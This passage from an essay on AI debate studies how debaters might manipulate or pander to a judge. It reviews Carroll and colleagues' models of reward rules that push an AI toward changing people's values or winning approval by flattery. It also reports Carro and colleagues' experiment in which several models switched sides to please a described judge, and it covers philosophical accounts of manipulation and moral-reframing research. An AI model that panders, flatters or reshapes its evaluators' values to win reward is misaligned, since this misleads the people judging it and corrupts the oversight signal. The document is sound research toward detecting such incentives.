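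The eighth rule, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It requires a policy to be "unambiguously desirable," meaning that the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, whichever cognitive state they ended up in. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one state without making it worse for another. The rule allows some influence. For example, Taylor can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck would be worst, so the system may encourage either career. Usually, however, a person's possible selves disagree more, and doing nothing is the only option left.

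Doing nothing isn't always right either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave her case the same numbers and structure as Bob's, so any rule that depends only on these will treat the two alike. If the trainer should nudge Diana and the other system should leave Bob alone, the reason must come from something outside the model.

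Carroll and colleagues argued that a defense of real-time reward based on Bob's net gain assumes we can compare scores given by different versions of a person. To show the problem with this assumption, they constructed a case in which both versions of a person would rather the AI did nothing, but one version gives higher scores to everything. Real-time reward therefore rewards the system for keeping the person in the high-scoring state, against the wishes of both versions.

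They concluded that all eight rules either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They designed their tiny examples to expose failures, so the examples show that each rule can go wrong but not how often it would. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agreed that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction and argued that designers should accept influence as inevitable and set limits on it. Their model separates a person's beliefs from their preferences, which would help in studying debate. But one of their proposed limits is that the person should not regret the outcome when judging it by their final preferences. This has the same problem as final reward, since the AI may have shaped those preferences. They also proposed other limits, including one on conflict among a person's own preferences, but haven't tested the approach.

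### What this implies for debate

Carroll and colleagues applied their model to ordinary training from human feedback, in which a person reads a response and then rates it. They saw this as similar to final reward, because reading the response may change the person's mind before they rate it, and they warned that an AI might learn to win approval through flattery, an air of authority or hiding information. They didn't apply the model to debate, so extending it from Bob to a debate judge is an inference. Debate is even closer to final reward, because the judge reads several speeches written to persuade her and gives a single verdict at the end. If the speeches have changed her values, the changed values determine who gets the reward.

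Shorter debates wouldn't remove this incentive. Under real-time reward, the system converts Bob only if it has enough time to recover the 100 points it loses on the first day. Under final reward, it gains from converting him even if there is only one day, since he evaluates that day after he has changed. A debater in a short debate has fewer chances to change the judge, but it is not penalized for doing so.

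Researchers could instead score debates by the judge's earlier values. They would record the triage judge's weights before the debate, ask about her beliefs afterward, and calculate the winner from the two. A debater who reported a real trial would still win, with a score of +0.06. A debater who persuaded her to care more about lives and less about equality would lose, because her old weights and unchanged beliefs would again give −0.06. Debaters would therefore no longer gain directly from changing her weights.

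This has several drawbacks. The debater who invented the trial also scores +0.06, so training rewards exploiting existing values as much as before, and a debater that can no longer win by changing weights has more reason to try it. Redefining "equal treatment" also goes undetected, because it leaves the judge's weights unchanged. The method would count this as a change of belief and give the debater the win, even if the debater had replaced one of the judge's values with another.

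The larger problem is that scoring arguments by the judge's old values locks those values in, because debaters get no reward for changing them, even for the better. Suppose the debate honestly convinced the judge to care about a fair span of life, a value new to her. The argument that convinced her would get no credit. Neither would an argument that led a prejudiced judge to give up her prejudice, though Carro and colleagues and others study debate on moral questions partly because training signals on such questions could amplify biases.

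Requiring both the earlier and the later judge to approve, in the spirit of ParetoUD, would stop a debater from winning through changed weights alone. But it would also block the honest argument about a fair span of life. A debate judge also has to name a winner and can't choose inaction, so if her earlier and later verdicts disagree, the designers must either throw out the result or use one of the two. Using the earlier verdict would favor whichever side she started on.

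The choice also arises when a model of the judge replaces a person during training. A model trained on verdicts that people gave after debates will reproduce any changes the debates made to their values. If it is trained instead on values that people reported before the debates, debaters will keep training against those values even if the people have since changed their minds.

### Do models play to the judge?

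Carro and colleagues tested whether a debater would abandon its own opinion to suit a judge, which is one way of exploiting existing values. They started with 300 subjective questions. Most were about moral scenarios, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he has, and others were about contested issues, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question five times to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) and treated each model's most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model's answer changed, leaving 145.

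The researchers next had the models choose which side to defend. With no description of the judge, the models rarely departed from their prior views. When given a description of a judge whose personality was at odds with those views, they switched sides far more often. Claude and Gemini switched more in consultancy, where they would face no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more in debate. Having an opponent therefore didn't reliably reduce pandering.

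These models hadn't trained on debates for the experiment. Their instructions were to convince the judge and win, so the switching shows what they do when told to win, which may differ from what they would learn through training. Still, training could reinforce a model's existing tendency to adjust its position to the judge. Where researchers assign the sides, a model could pander only through its choice of arguments.

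The debaters' instructions described a judge with a particular personality, but the actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers had told to be analytical and objective. The experiment therefore shows that models are willing to pander, but it can't show that pandering wins debates. Carro and colleagues also left open how a model's choice of side affects its chances of winning.

Carro and colleagues' other main finding seems to point the opposite way. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for their own prior views than when arguing against them. The researchers took this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since a model that argues against its own view is in a sense lying. But when another model, GPT-5, compared the arguments directly, it rated the ones against a model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence,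 even though they had been less persuasive.

The judge's own opinions may explain this. On a given question, it chose the same side in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues inferred that its prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. If the judge shared many of the debaters' moral views, as seems likely on questions like the one about the personal trainer, a model arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the judge's. The models' advantage would then come from agreeing with the judge rather than from sincerity, and training on those verdicts would reward that agreement.

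## What makes influence on a judge manipulative?

A debater that invents evidence is plainly dishonest, but it is harder to say which of its other tactics are manipulative. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. They broadly agree that manipulation fails to respect the target's reasoning, but disagree about what that failure is.

Their disagreement affects how we should classify quite ordinary tactics. Suppose the debater in favor of the triage system makes three moves, none of which contains a false statement:

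- **The list.** It names five hospitals where deaths fell after the system arrived and leaves out three where they didn't.
- **The story.** It describes a father of two who died in a waiting room after a nurse mistook his heart attack for indigestion. The judge already knew how often such deaths happen.
- **The stress.** In every speech it repeats that saving lives matters most, without ever arguing for this.

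The list makes the judge expect the system to do more for a value she already holds. The story and the stress don't change her factual beliefs, but they may make her give more weight to saving lives.

### Does manipulation bypass reason?

The most popular view is that manipulators bypass or subvert a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a hidden message makes someone want a drink without thinking about it. But if manipulation had to shut out reason entirely, almost nothing in ordinary life would count, since guilt trips and exaggeration work on people who are thinking about what to do.

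A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which covers too much. A graphic film about texting while driving may tell viewers nothing new, yet few people would call it manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview. We could count fitting emotions as part of reason, but then we would need a theory of which emotions fit.

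Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argued that the view also misses real cases of manipulation. He considered several definitions of "bypass or subvert" and, for each, found a case of manipulation it didn't cover.

A manipulator need not bypass a person's reason or interfere with it. When a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters, his plan depends on their inferring that he is like them. Officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law do interfere with reason, because the fear makes people give safety too much weight. But a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment can tell her that 10% of patients die rather than that 90% survive, which exploits an existing flaw in her reasoning without interfering with it.

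Gorin then argued that people can be manipulated even when their reason serves their own ends. In his example, Jacques believes that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques kills himself. Jacques made no mistake in reasoning from his beliefs and values, and James exploited those values without changing them.

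The last definition is that manipulators stop people from responding to the reasons there really are, whatever those people believe. Gorin's counterexample is a presidential candidate named Green, who cares only about global warming. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. Gorin thinks she has acted manipulatively because she chose her platform only for its effect, even if the policies are the right ones and people therefore vote for her for good reasons. He concludes that people can manipulate others using only sound arguments.

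Green's case is less clear than the others, because she conceals how much global warming matters to her and most of her voters oppose what she plans to do about it. A defender of the older view could say she misled them about what they were voting for. A debater has no such secret if the judge knows it is arguing to win. If the debater reports a real trial fully and accurately, and the judge changes her vote because of the trial, it is hard to see how the debater has wronged her, whatever its motive.

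Manipulation therefore can't be defined as bypassing reason, but asking whether the judge's reason was bypassed still helps in assessing her verdict. If she responded well to good reasons, her verdict is sound even if the debater was willing to use bad ones. The debater's motive matters more for predicting what it will do next. Gorin also described someone who gives honest advice for two months so that the listener will believe one big lie. A judge who meets the same debater many times could face the same strategy.

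### Trickery and pressure

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compared manipulators to people operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, people's beliefs are true and they attend to the relevant ones. Their desires match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. Noggle's main example is Iago, who uses mostly hints and misleading evidence to lead Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful.

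Another of his examples is closer to the stress. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and when it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so his sulking hasn't changed her beliefs about that. He is trying to make his preference count for more than it should.

Their agreement to take turns settles how much Hansel's preference should count, but nothing similar settles how much saving lives should count against equal treatment. Noggle acknowledged that reasonable people often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for. Some philosophers with this kind of view, including Noggle in 1996, use the manipulator's own standard of what is faulty. But a debater arguing for an assigned side may have no opinion about the right weights. Others use an objective standard, but then someone would have to know the right weights before deciding whether the debater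 had manipulated the judge. A third option is to use the weights the judge would endorse on reflection.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* raises a different objection, that manipulators don't aim to make people violate norms. The violation is a side effect of getting what they want. The trickery account also misses some familiar tactics, such as nagging. A teenager who nags for a new phone needn't deceive anyone or create a faulty attitude.

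Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whose account is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient doubts that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. This view can't account for Iago, who misdirects Othello without pressuring him, and most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one kind of manipulation. Noggle has more recently tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work through mistakes. On his account, trickery produces a faulty attitude, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgment.

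A debater can pressure a judge by making a vote against it embarrassing, though it usually can't punish the judge for that vote. The debater in the driving charge example did this by telling the judge that serious people outgrow their worries about poor drivers.

### Hidden influence and indifference

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This explains why people feel played when they find out that someone has manipulated them. The definition also covers the doctor who quotes the death rate.

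Susser and colleagues argued that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account when they decide. They suggested that people who seem to manipulate openly are usually trying and failing to hide it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replied that some manipulation is done openly. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

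Klenk's example of Zaire challenges the view that manipulation must be hidden. Zaire works in online marketing and knows why she sees more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She tries to ignore them but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that, on this view, manipulation stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it, even by luck. Policymakers might then try to educate the targets instead of restraining the manipulators.

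In Klenk's own account, manipulators choose a method for getting someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons to do so. This fits Green, who would have used bad arguments if they had worked better, and a video recommender that offers whatever keeps people watching. Klenk first called this carelessness but preferred "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), because manipulators often plan with great care.

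The account seems to cover a lot, including Cohen's example of a customer smiling at a clerk, if the customer smiles only to get better service. Klenk accepts that too many AI systems could count as manipulative under it. But he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects it is often permissible, for example when parents influence young children.

### Where the verdicts differ

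| Account | The list | The story | The stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, since she reasons from the facts | Only on the looser version | Only on the looser version |
| Trickery | Yes, if it deliberately omits relevant facts | Yes, if it aims to give these deaths undue weight | Yes, if it aims to give saving lives undue weight |
| Pressure | No | Only if it makes voting no feel shameful | Only if it wears her down |
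| Hidden influence | Yes, if she couldn't easily discover the omission | Only if its effect on her is hidden | Only if its effect on her is hidden |
| Indifference | Yes, if the debater cares only about winning | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

The trickery account explains most directly what is wrong with the list, and we can check whether it applies by looking up the missing hospitals. Whether the story and the stress are manipulative on this account depends on how much saving lives should count, which may be what the two sides disagree about. The other accounts don't depend on that question, but they can fail to cover a value change that the judge would regret. If she doesn't feel pressed and can see what the debater is doing, neither the pressure account nor the hidden-influence account would count the stress as manipulation, however far it moved her.

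The indifference account treats all three moves alike, and it would treat an honest report of a good trial the same way if the debater chose it only to win. This conclusion may be avoidable, because Klenk interprets a system's aims in terms of its function, so his test depends on why the system came to use its method. If opponents reliably defeat arguments that reveal no good reasons, training will favor arguments that survive partly because they do reveal reasons. An honest report could then pass Klenk's test, while repeatedly stressing one value would pass only if judges resisted mere repetition. Whether trained debaters are indifferent in his sense would therefore depend on how well debate filters out bad arguments.

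Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover every case. Cohen thinks instances of manipulation only resemble one another to varying degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill argues that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether it is a problem. For the list, that feature is the missing hospitals, and for the stress, it is the extra weight that no argument supports.

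### How AI researchers have used these accounts

A year before the paper on Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, described manipulation along four dimensions:

- **Incentives.** Does influencing people increase the system's reward in training?
- **Intent.** Can we understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective?
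- **Covertness.** How unaware are people of the way the system is trying to change them?
- **Harm.** Does the influence leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues found problems with defining manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness or harm. A system may never act on an incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. People may be unaware of many things about a system, and it is unclear which of them matter for covertness. Judging harm requires a view about which changes in a person are bad. Carroll, Chan and colleagues thought covertness was probably necessary for manipulation, but they didn't settle on a definition. They also noted that true statements can manipulate, as when someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane mentions recent crashes.

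*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Both are outputs likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behavior, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. By this definition, a debater who changes a judge's values with sound reasons hasn't manipulated her.

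El-Sayed and colleagues also separated harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Someone persuaded by good reasons to adopt a healthier diet may still develop an eating disorder, so a fair process can have a harmful outcome. Manipulation harms people's autonomy even if the outcome is good. This distinction is useful for debates about values, because observers who disagree about the right verdict can still examine how a debater persuaded the judge.

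El-Sayed and colleagues' catalog of persuasive techniques gives only partial guidance on the three moves. They put cherry-picking, which describes the list, in a group they rated as an intermediate risk of harm, and fearmongering, which can work by exaggerating minor dangers through repetition, in a higher-risk group. But the stress doesn't exaggerate any danger, and the story describes a real one. They also acknowledged that emotions can inform good reasoning and that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

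Other AI researchers still associate manipulation with hidden influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them. This definition works well for an adviser that secretly promotes a product. It is less useful for debate, where the judge knows each side's objective from the start and could still end up with values she would reject.

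### Does a debater need intentions?

Manipulation does not seem to require a conscious plan like Iago's, even in people. If it did, AI debaters might be incapable of it. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that someone can manipulate by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how, without realizing that they have this aim. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives lavish presents to neglectful relatives, seemingly to make them feel guilty, though she has no conscious intention of doing so.

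The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries different website designs and keeps those that change users' behavior. It may arrive at designs we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers have variously suggested that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, that it manipulates because nothing in it reflects a concern for how its influence works, or that the manipulation lies in its designers' failure to take enough care. Debate training selects arguments in a similar way, so the same three explanations apply to it.

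The definition of intent that Carroll, Chan and colleagues used doesn't require consciousness. A debater would clearly meet it if its written reasoning included a plan to soften this particular judge with a sad story. Without such a record, researchers could change what the judge responds to and see whether the debater changes its tactics to keep its influence. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the models that switched sides to suit a described judge showed some of this flexibility, though they were choosing positions rather than tactics.

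Intent helps distinguish a learned strategy from an accident, and so predict whether the debater will do the same thing again. It matters less to the judge, because if the debater's emphasis leads her to weigh her values in a way she would reject, that weighting is just as faulty whether the debater planned the emphasis or training happened to reward it.

### Has the judge consented?

A judge in a debate usually knows that both sides are advocates. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argued that if people are aware of an influence and meaningfully agree to it, it is persuasion and not manipulation. Many philosophers also think manipulation is presumptively wrong but that the presumption can lapse, as with misdirection in games or playing on an audience's emotions in a drama. Courts are a closer comparison to debate, and Cohen says that lawyers manipulate jurors and could hardly do their job well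 otherwise.

She probably accepted one-sided lists when she agreed to judge a debate. She knows that each debater will choose favorable facts, and she can wait for the other side to supply the rest. But this protects her only if the opponent is competent. If the opponent doesn't know about the three missing hospitals, she may suspect that something is missing but won't know what. In a consultancy she may have the same suspicion and no opponent to help her. She also hasn't agreed to invented evidence, unless the rules allow it and she knows that they do.

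The judge's consent covers less of the effect that the story and the stress may have on her. She has agreed to hear appeals to her values, but not necessarily to every change they might cause. Zaire understood the advertisements and still couldn't discount them. A judge who suspects that a story has moved her doesn't know by how much, so she may correct too little or too much.

She also can't consent on behalf of everyone the verdict affects. If the hospital follows the verdict, it will affect patients, and if the verdict serves as a training signal, it will shape answers given to people who never saw the debate. Similarly, a defendant has grounds to complain if a lawyer plays on a juror's feelings, even if the juror is willing to let him.

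## When is appealing to values the judge already holds a fair argument?

A judge who agrees to hear a debate about values expects both sides to appeal to her own. A debater can hardly argue for the triage system without saying what it would do for something the judge cares about. Several philosophers have defended arguing this way, and one held that only an appeal to values a person already holds could give that person a reason to act.

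### Starting from what the judge accepts

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke described a way to "press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions." He called it *argumentum ad hominem*, a term that now usually means a personal attack. According to David Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, seventeenth-century logic textbooks also applied the term to any argument from an opponent's concessions, and Galileo used it for arguments from premises that his opponent accepted but he did not.

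Locke seems to have had no moral objection to arguing from an opponent's concessions. Longaker, in *The Unethical Ad Hominem*, found that Locke put up with such arguments in public debates about religious toleration but objected on ethical grounds to guilt by association. Locke did think that arguments from concessions proved little, because showing that someone else is wrong doesn't show that you are right. If a debater convinces the triage judge that her vote against the system conflicts with her principles, she can revise the principles instead of changing her vote.

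Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, in *The New Rhetoric* (1958), thought that a speaker has to start from something the audience already accepts, because an argument from a premise the audience rejects begs the question, even if the premise is true. They also thought that most audiences share most values and differ mainly in how they rank them. That fits the triage case, where both debaters can assume that the judge cares about lives and equality, and disagree about how much each should count. But Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguished arguments meant to persuade a particular audience from arguments meant to convince every reasonable person. An argument fitted to one judge's ranking may persuade her without giving anyone else a reason to agree.

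Bernard Williams argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about, including their desires, loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation. If he was right, an argument that connects with none of the judge's concerns gives her no reason. Williams thought those concerns could change, since imagining an option more fully can create a new desire or remove an old one. He also thought people could be wrong about what they have reason to do. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the bottle in front of him contains petrol. He has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does.

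### Premises the debater doesn't share

An AI debater assigned a side may not hold the values it appeals to, or any values at all. John Rawls considered the human version of this problem in "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997). He wanted citizens to justify basic laws to each other with reasons that people of different religions and philosophies could all accept. Some believers think their faith forbids this. Rawls suggested that an outsider could argue from what she takes to be their own doctrine to show them that it allows, say, religious freedom. He called this "reasoning from conjecture".

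An outsider who appeals to the judge's values looks insincere, because she is relying on premises she thinks are false. The politician in Gorin's example, who doubts that God exists and quotes Scripture to win votes, seems to be doing the same thing. Rawls's answer was to require the speaker to say that she doesn't hold the premises and explain why she is arguing from them.

Micah Schwartzman's "The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture" develops Rawls's idea and defends it against the charge of insincerity. Under Rawls's condition, the speaker claims only that *if* you believe this doctrine, you have reason to accept this conclusion, and she can sincerely believe that claim. The politician fails the condition because he wants voters to think he shares their faith. A speaker who announced her disbelief would also fail it if she privately thought that the doctrine, properly read, supported the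 opposite conclusion.

Schwartzman also answered the objection that outsiders lack the authority to interpret someone else's doctrine. A debater faces a milder version of this problem, since it may misread what the judge cares about. The debater can be open more easily, because the judge knows it is an advocate. It can say, "You care about equal treatment, and this is what the system would do to it," without pretending to share that value.

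Some people still dislike the practice. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 American liberals whether they would use a message that appealed to their opponents' values. Those who supported using it expected it to work, while those who opposed it worried about their own integrity.

### Experiments with moral reframing

Psychologists call it moral reframing when someone argues for a position by appealing to the moral values of an audience that tends to oppose it. Most experiments on moral reframing draw on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, American liberals put more weight on harm and fairness than conservatives do, while conservatives put more weight on the other three.

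In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) gave each of 308 people one of three articles. One described the harm people do to nature, one described pollution and contamination and urged readers to purify the environment, and one covered the history of neckties. Readers who were more conservative expressed attitudes 0.60 points greener after the purity article than after the harm article, and 0.39 points greener than after the necktie article. Liberals' attitudes did not differ significantly between the articles.

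The same psychologists then tried other issues and reframed conservative positions for liberals as well. Feinberg and Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) reports four experiments, each with between 258 and 306 people, who gave all their answers on five-point scales.

| Position argued for | Value appealed to | Intended audience | Article for comparison | Gain in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act | Purity | Conservatives | Fairness | 0.38 |
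| High military spending | Fairness | Liberals | Loyalty and authority | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty | Conservatives | History of skiing | 0.52 |
| English as the official language | Fairness | Liberals | History of neckties | 0.42 |

These gains are moderate, and the results for "conservatives" are about people slightly right of center. The samples leaned liberal, and the researchers estimated the effect on conservatives at one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. That is between 4.4 and 4.9 on their seven-point scale of ideology, where 4 is the middle.

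Few people appeal to their audience's values without help. When Feinberg and Willer offered liberals a chance at a $50 bonus for persuading conservatives to support same-sex marriage, 74% wrote arguments that fit liberal values and only 9% wrote arguments that fit conservative ones. When conservatives wrote to liberals about making English the official language, 70% appealed to conservative values and 8% to liberal ones.

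Later attempts have had mixed results. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, preregistered their study, publishing the plan before they collected data. They showed 705 Americans either a plain environmental message or one built around loyalty, authority or purity. Conservatives reported weaker intentions to conserve than liberals, and none of the moral messages narrowed the gap compared with the plain one. The plain message also urged people to protect the environment, so this was a harder test than the 2013 experiment's comparison with a text about neckties. The study also measured what people intended to do, while the 2013 experiment measured attitudes and beliefs.

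A second failure concerns a 2016 paper on patriotic appeals. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* reported that these appeals reduced political divisions over the environment. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) tried to reproduce the result in two preregistered studies, reported in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*. The appeals did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together in either study.

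Appeals to an audience's values have also succeeded. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) reports that a message about sanctity made conservatives more pro-environmental in a sample of 699 Turkish speakers. *Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates* (Mernyk, Voelkel and Willer, 2022) reports two experiments with 4,138 people, in which a presidential candidate gained support by presenting progressive economic policies in terms of values with wider appeal. *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) describes a test of 17 messages about climate change. An appeal to the purity of the land moved Republicans to take financial action such as donating, but the most consistently effective message told people that collective action works and feels good. *Framing Morality*, a review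 of 57 experiments, similarly found that moral appeals can work, especially when they match the audience's values, but that non-moral appeals often did as well or better.

One reason for the mixed record may be that researchers guessed their audience's values from its politics. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, asked people what they valued most before writing to them. Across three experiments with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives gave the same answer, care and compassion. Messages matched to a person's top value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for climate policy. Mismatched messages backfired among moderates and conservatives. The finding that most conservatives put care first is hard to reconcile with the 2013 experiment, in which an article about harm, the opposite of care, did worse among conservatives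 than one about purity. Still, the results suggest that a debater should find out what the judge cares about before appealing to it.

Kalla, Levine and Broockman tested appeals to people's existing values in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, a field experiment with 1,034 voters. Canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, 52 in all, talked to voters about abortion, listened for each voter's moral values and tailored their appeals to them. The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they also changed views on policy. An earlier study of long conversations about abortion had found no effect on attitudes. The canvassers also listened sympathetically and told stories, which may have contributed to the results. Kalla told KFF Health News that they worked the voter's values into a story about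 someone's abortion, so it is hard to separate the effect of the values from the effect of the story.

### Did the experiments leave people's values alone?

The experiment on military spending provides the best evidence that reframing uses values without changing them. The fairness article argued that the military helps disadvantaged people escape poverty. Liberals who read it agreed 0.63 points more than other liberals that the military reduces inequality, and this difference statistically accounted for part of their greater support for spending. In the triage formula, the article seems to have raised *b*, their estimate of how well the military serves fairness. This did not require a change in *w*, the weight they gave to fairness.

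The experiment on official English supports the same conclusion. Feinberg and Willer measured people's values before they read anything and found that the fairness article persuaded those who already cared most about fairness. But they didn't measure those values again afterward. The article might have both relied on readers' concern for fairness and strengthened it, and Feinberg and Willer warned that appealing to an opponent's values could reinforce those values.

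Moral arguments seem to change more than factual beliefs in some cases. Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, found that moral arguments about new technologies persuaded people but also led them to see the issue in more moral terms and made them less willing to compromise. After a debate that used such arguments, a judge might hold the same values as before but refuse trade-offs she would have accepted earlier.

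The experiments show that people sometimes change their minds when an argument appeals to values they already hold, and that at least some of this effect works through their beliefs. They don't show that people's values stayed the same. Feinberg and Willer also didn't test whether the effects lasted or survived a reply from the other side, which a debater in training would always face.

### Four ways the appeal can go wrong

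Persuading a judge by appealing to values she already holds can still wrong her or lead her to a bad verdict. The problem may be in the argument, the debater or the judge herself, and the remedy depends on which it is.

Earlier, the triage judge voted for the system partly because she wanted educated families like hers to get their way, a value she would disown. Suppose that wish accounts for half of the 0.2 weight she gives to families' say. If we remove that half, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 and keep her favorable view of the appeals process (a *b* of 0.3), her score falls from +0.02 to −0.01. She would then reject the system, so the wish decided her vote.

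This is primarily a fault in the judge, since the debater's claim about appeals was true and the conclusion followed from what she cared about. Neblo's *Motive Matters* describes a similar case in politics, in which a person opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people and would otherwise oppose it less or not at all. There may be good arguments for his position, but they aren't why he holds it. A debater shares the blame only for knowingly appealing to such a motive. Feinberg and Willer's article supporting the Affordable Care Act on purity grounds comes uncomfortably close to doing this. It warned that a lack of insurance means more "unclean, infected, and diseased Americans," and a reader who realized he had been persuaded by revulsion at sick people might want to reconsider.

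**A false claim about what serves the judge's value** is a fault in the argument, whoever makes it. Suppose the debater reports in good faith a trial whose organizers mistakenly counted patients transferred to other hospitals as survivors. The judge believes the trial and approves a system that she would reject if she knew the true figures. The debater's honesty makes no difference to her verdict. If the debater invented the trial, the debater is also at fault, which is a reason to penalize it and distrust its other claims. The judge is to blame only if she could easily have checked.

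Reframed arguments are vulnerable to this fault because they rest on a claim that the audience may never have considered. If the military does little to reduce inequality, the liberals who came to support higher military spending made a mistake by their own standards. The 2013 experiment raises another doubt, because conservatives who read the purity article also became more likely to believe that humans are causing global warming. That belief is true, but pictures of litter and dirty water are poor evidence for it.

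Suppose the debater talks only about lives saved, and everything it says is correct. The system scores +0.5 on that value alone but −0.06 across all three of the judge's values. If she votes with only lives saved in mind, she approves a system she would reject after a moment's thought about equal treatment, even though she never decided that equality matters less.

The argument is incomplete by itself. But the two debaters share the work, so one that leaves equality to its opponent has broken no rule. If the opponent never mentions it, the debate as a whole has failed. The judge is then partly responsible, because she knows what she cares about and can bring it up herself. She can't do this with facts the debaters leave out, such as the three hospitals where deaths didn't fall.

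A debater may appeal to one judge's values in support of a position it would have opposed before another judge. Suppose two judges share the original judge's beliefs about the system but weigh values differently. A surgeon gives lives saved a weight of 0.6 and equal treatment 0.2, a civil rights lawyer reverses these, and both give families' say 0.2. The system scores +0.16 under the surgeon's weights and −0.28 under the lawyer's. A debater free to choose its side could argue for the system before the surgeon and against it before the lawyer, much as models have switched sides to suit a described judge. It could do this without saying anything false, and each judge would reach the verdict her own values support.

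Any fault here lies with the arguer rather than the argument. When a debater picks whichever side will please the judge, its choice is not evidence for that side. This harms her only if she treats the choice as evidence, as she might treat a doctor's recommendation of the system. If researchers assign the sides and she knows it, she loses nothing. Moral reframing is different because the writer defends one conclusion throughout and changes only the reasons. But if a debater told the surgeon that the system treats poor patients well and told the lawyer that it treats them badly, at least one of the claims would be false, and the argument itself would be at fault.

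### A standard for fair appeals

An appeal to a judge's existing values is fair if she would keep her verdict after learning which of her values decided it, which claims were false and what both sides left out. The debater's motives matter only if she relied on them. This test is narrower than most accounts of manipulation because it covers only the debate's effect on her verdict. Under some of those accounts, a debater is also manipulative if it doesn't care whether its arguments are good.

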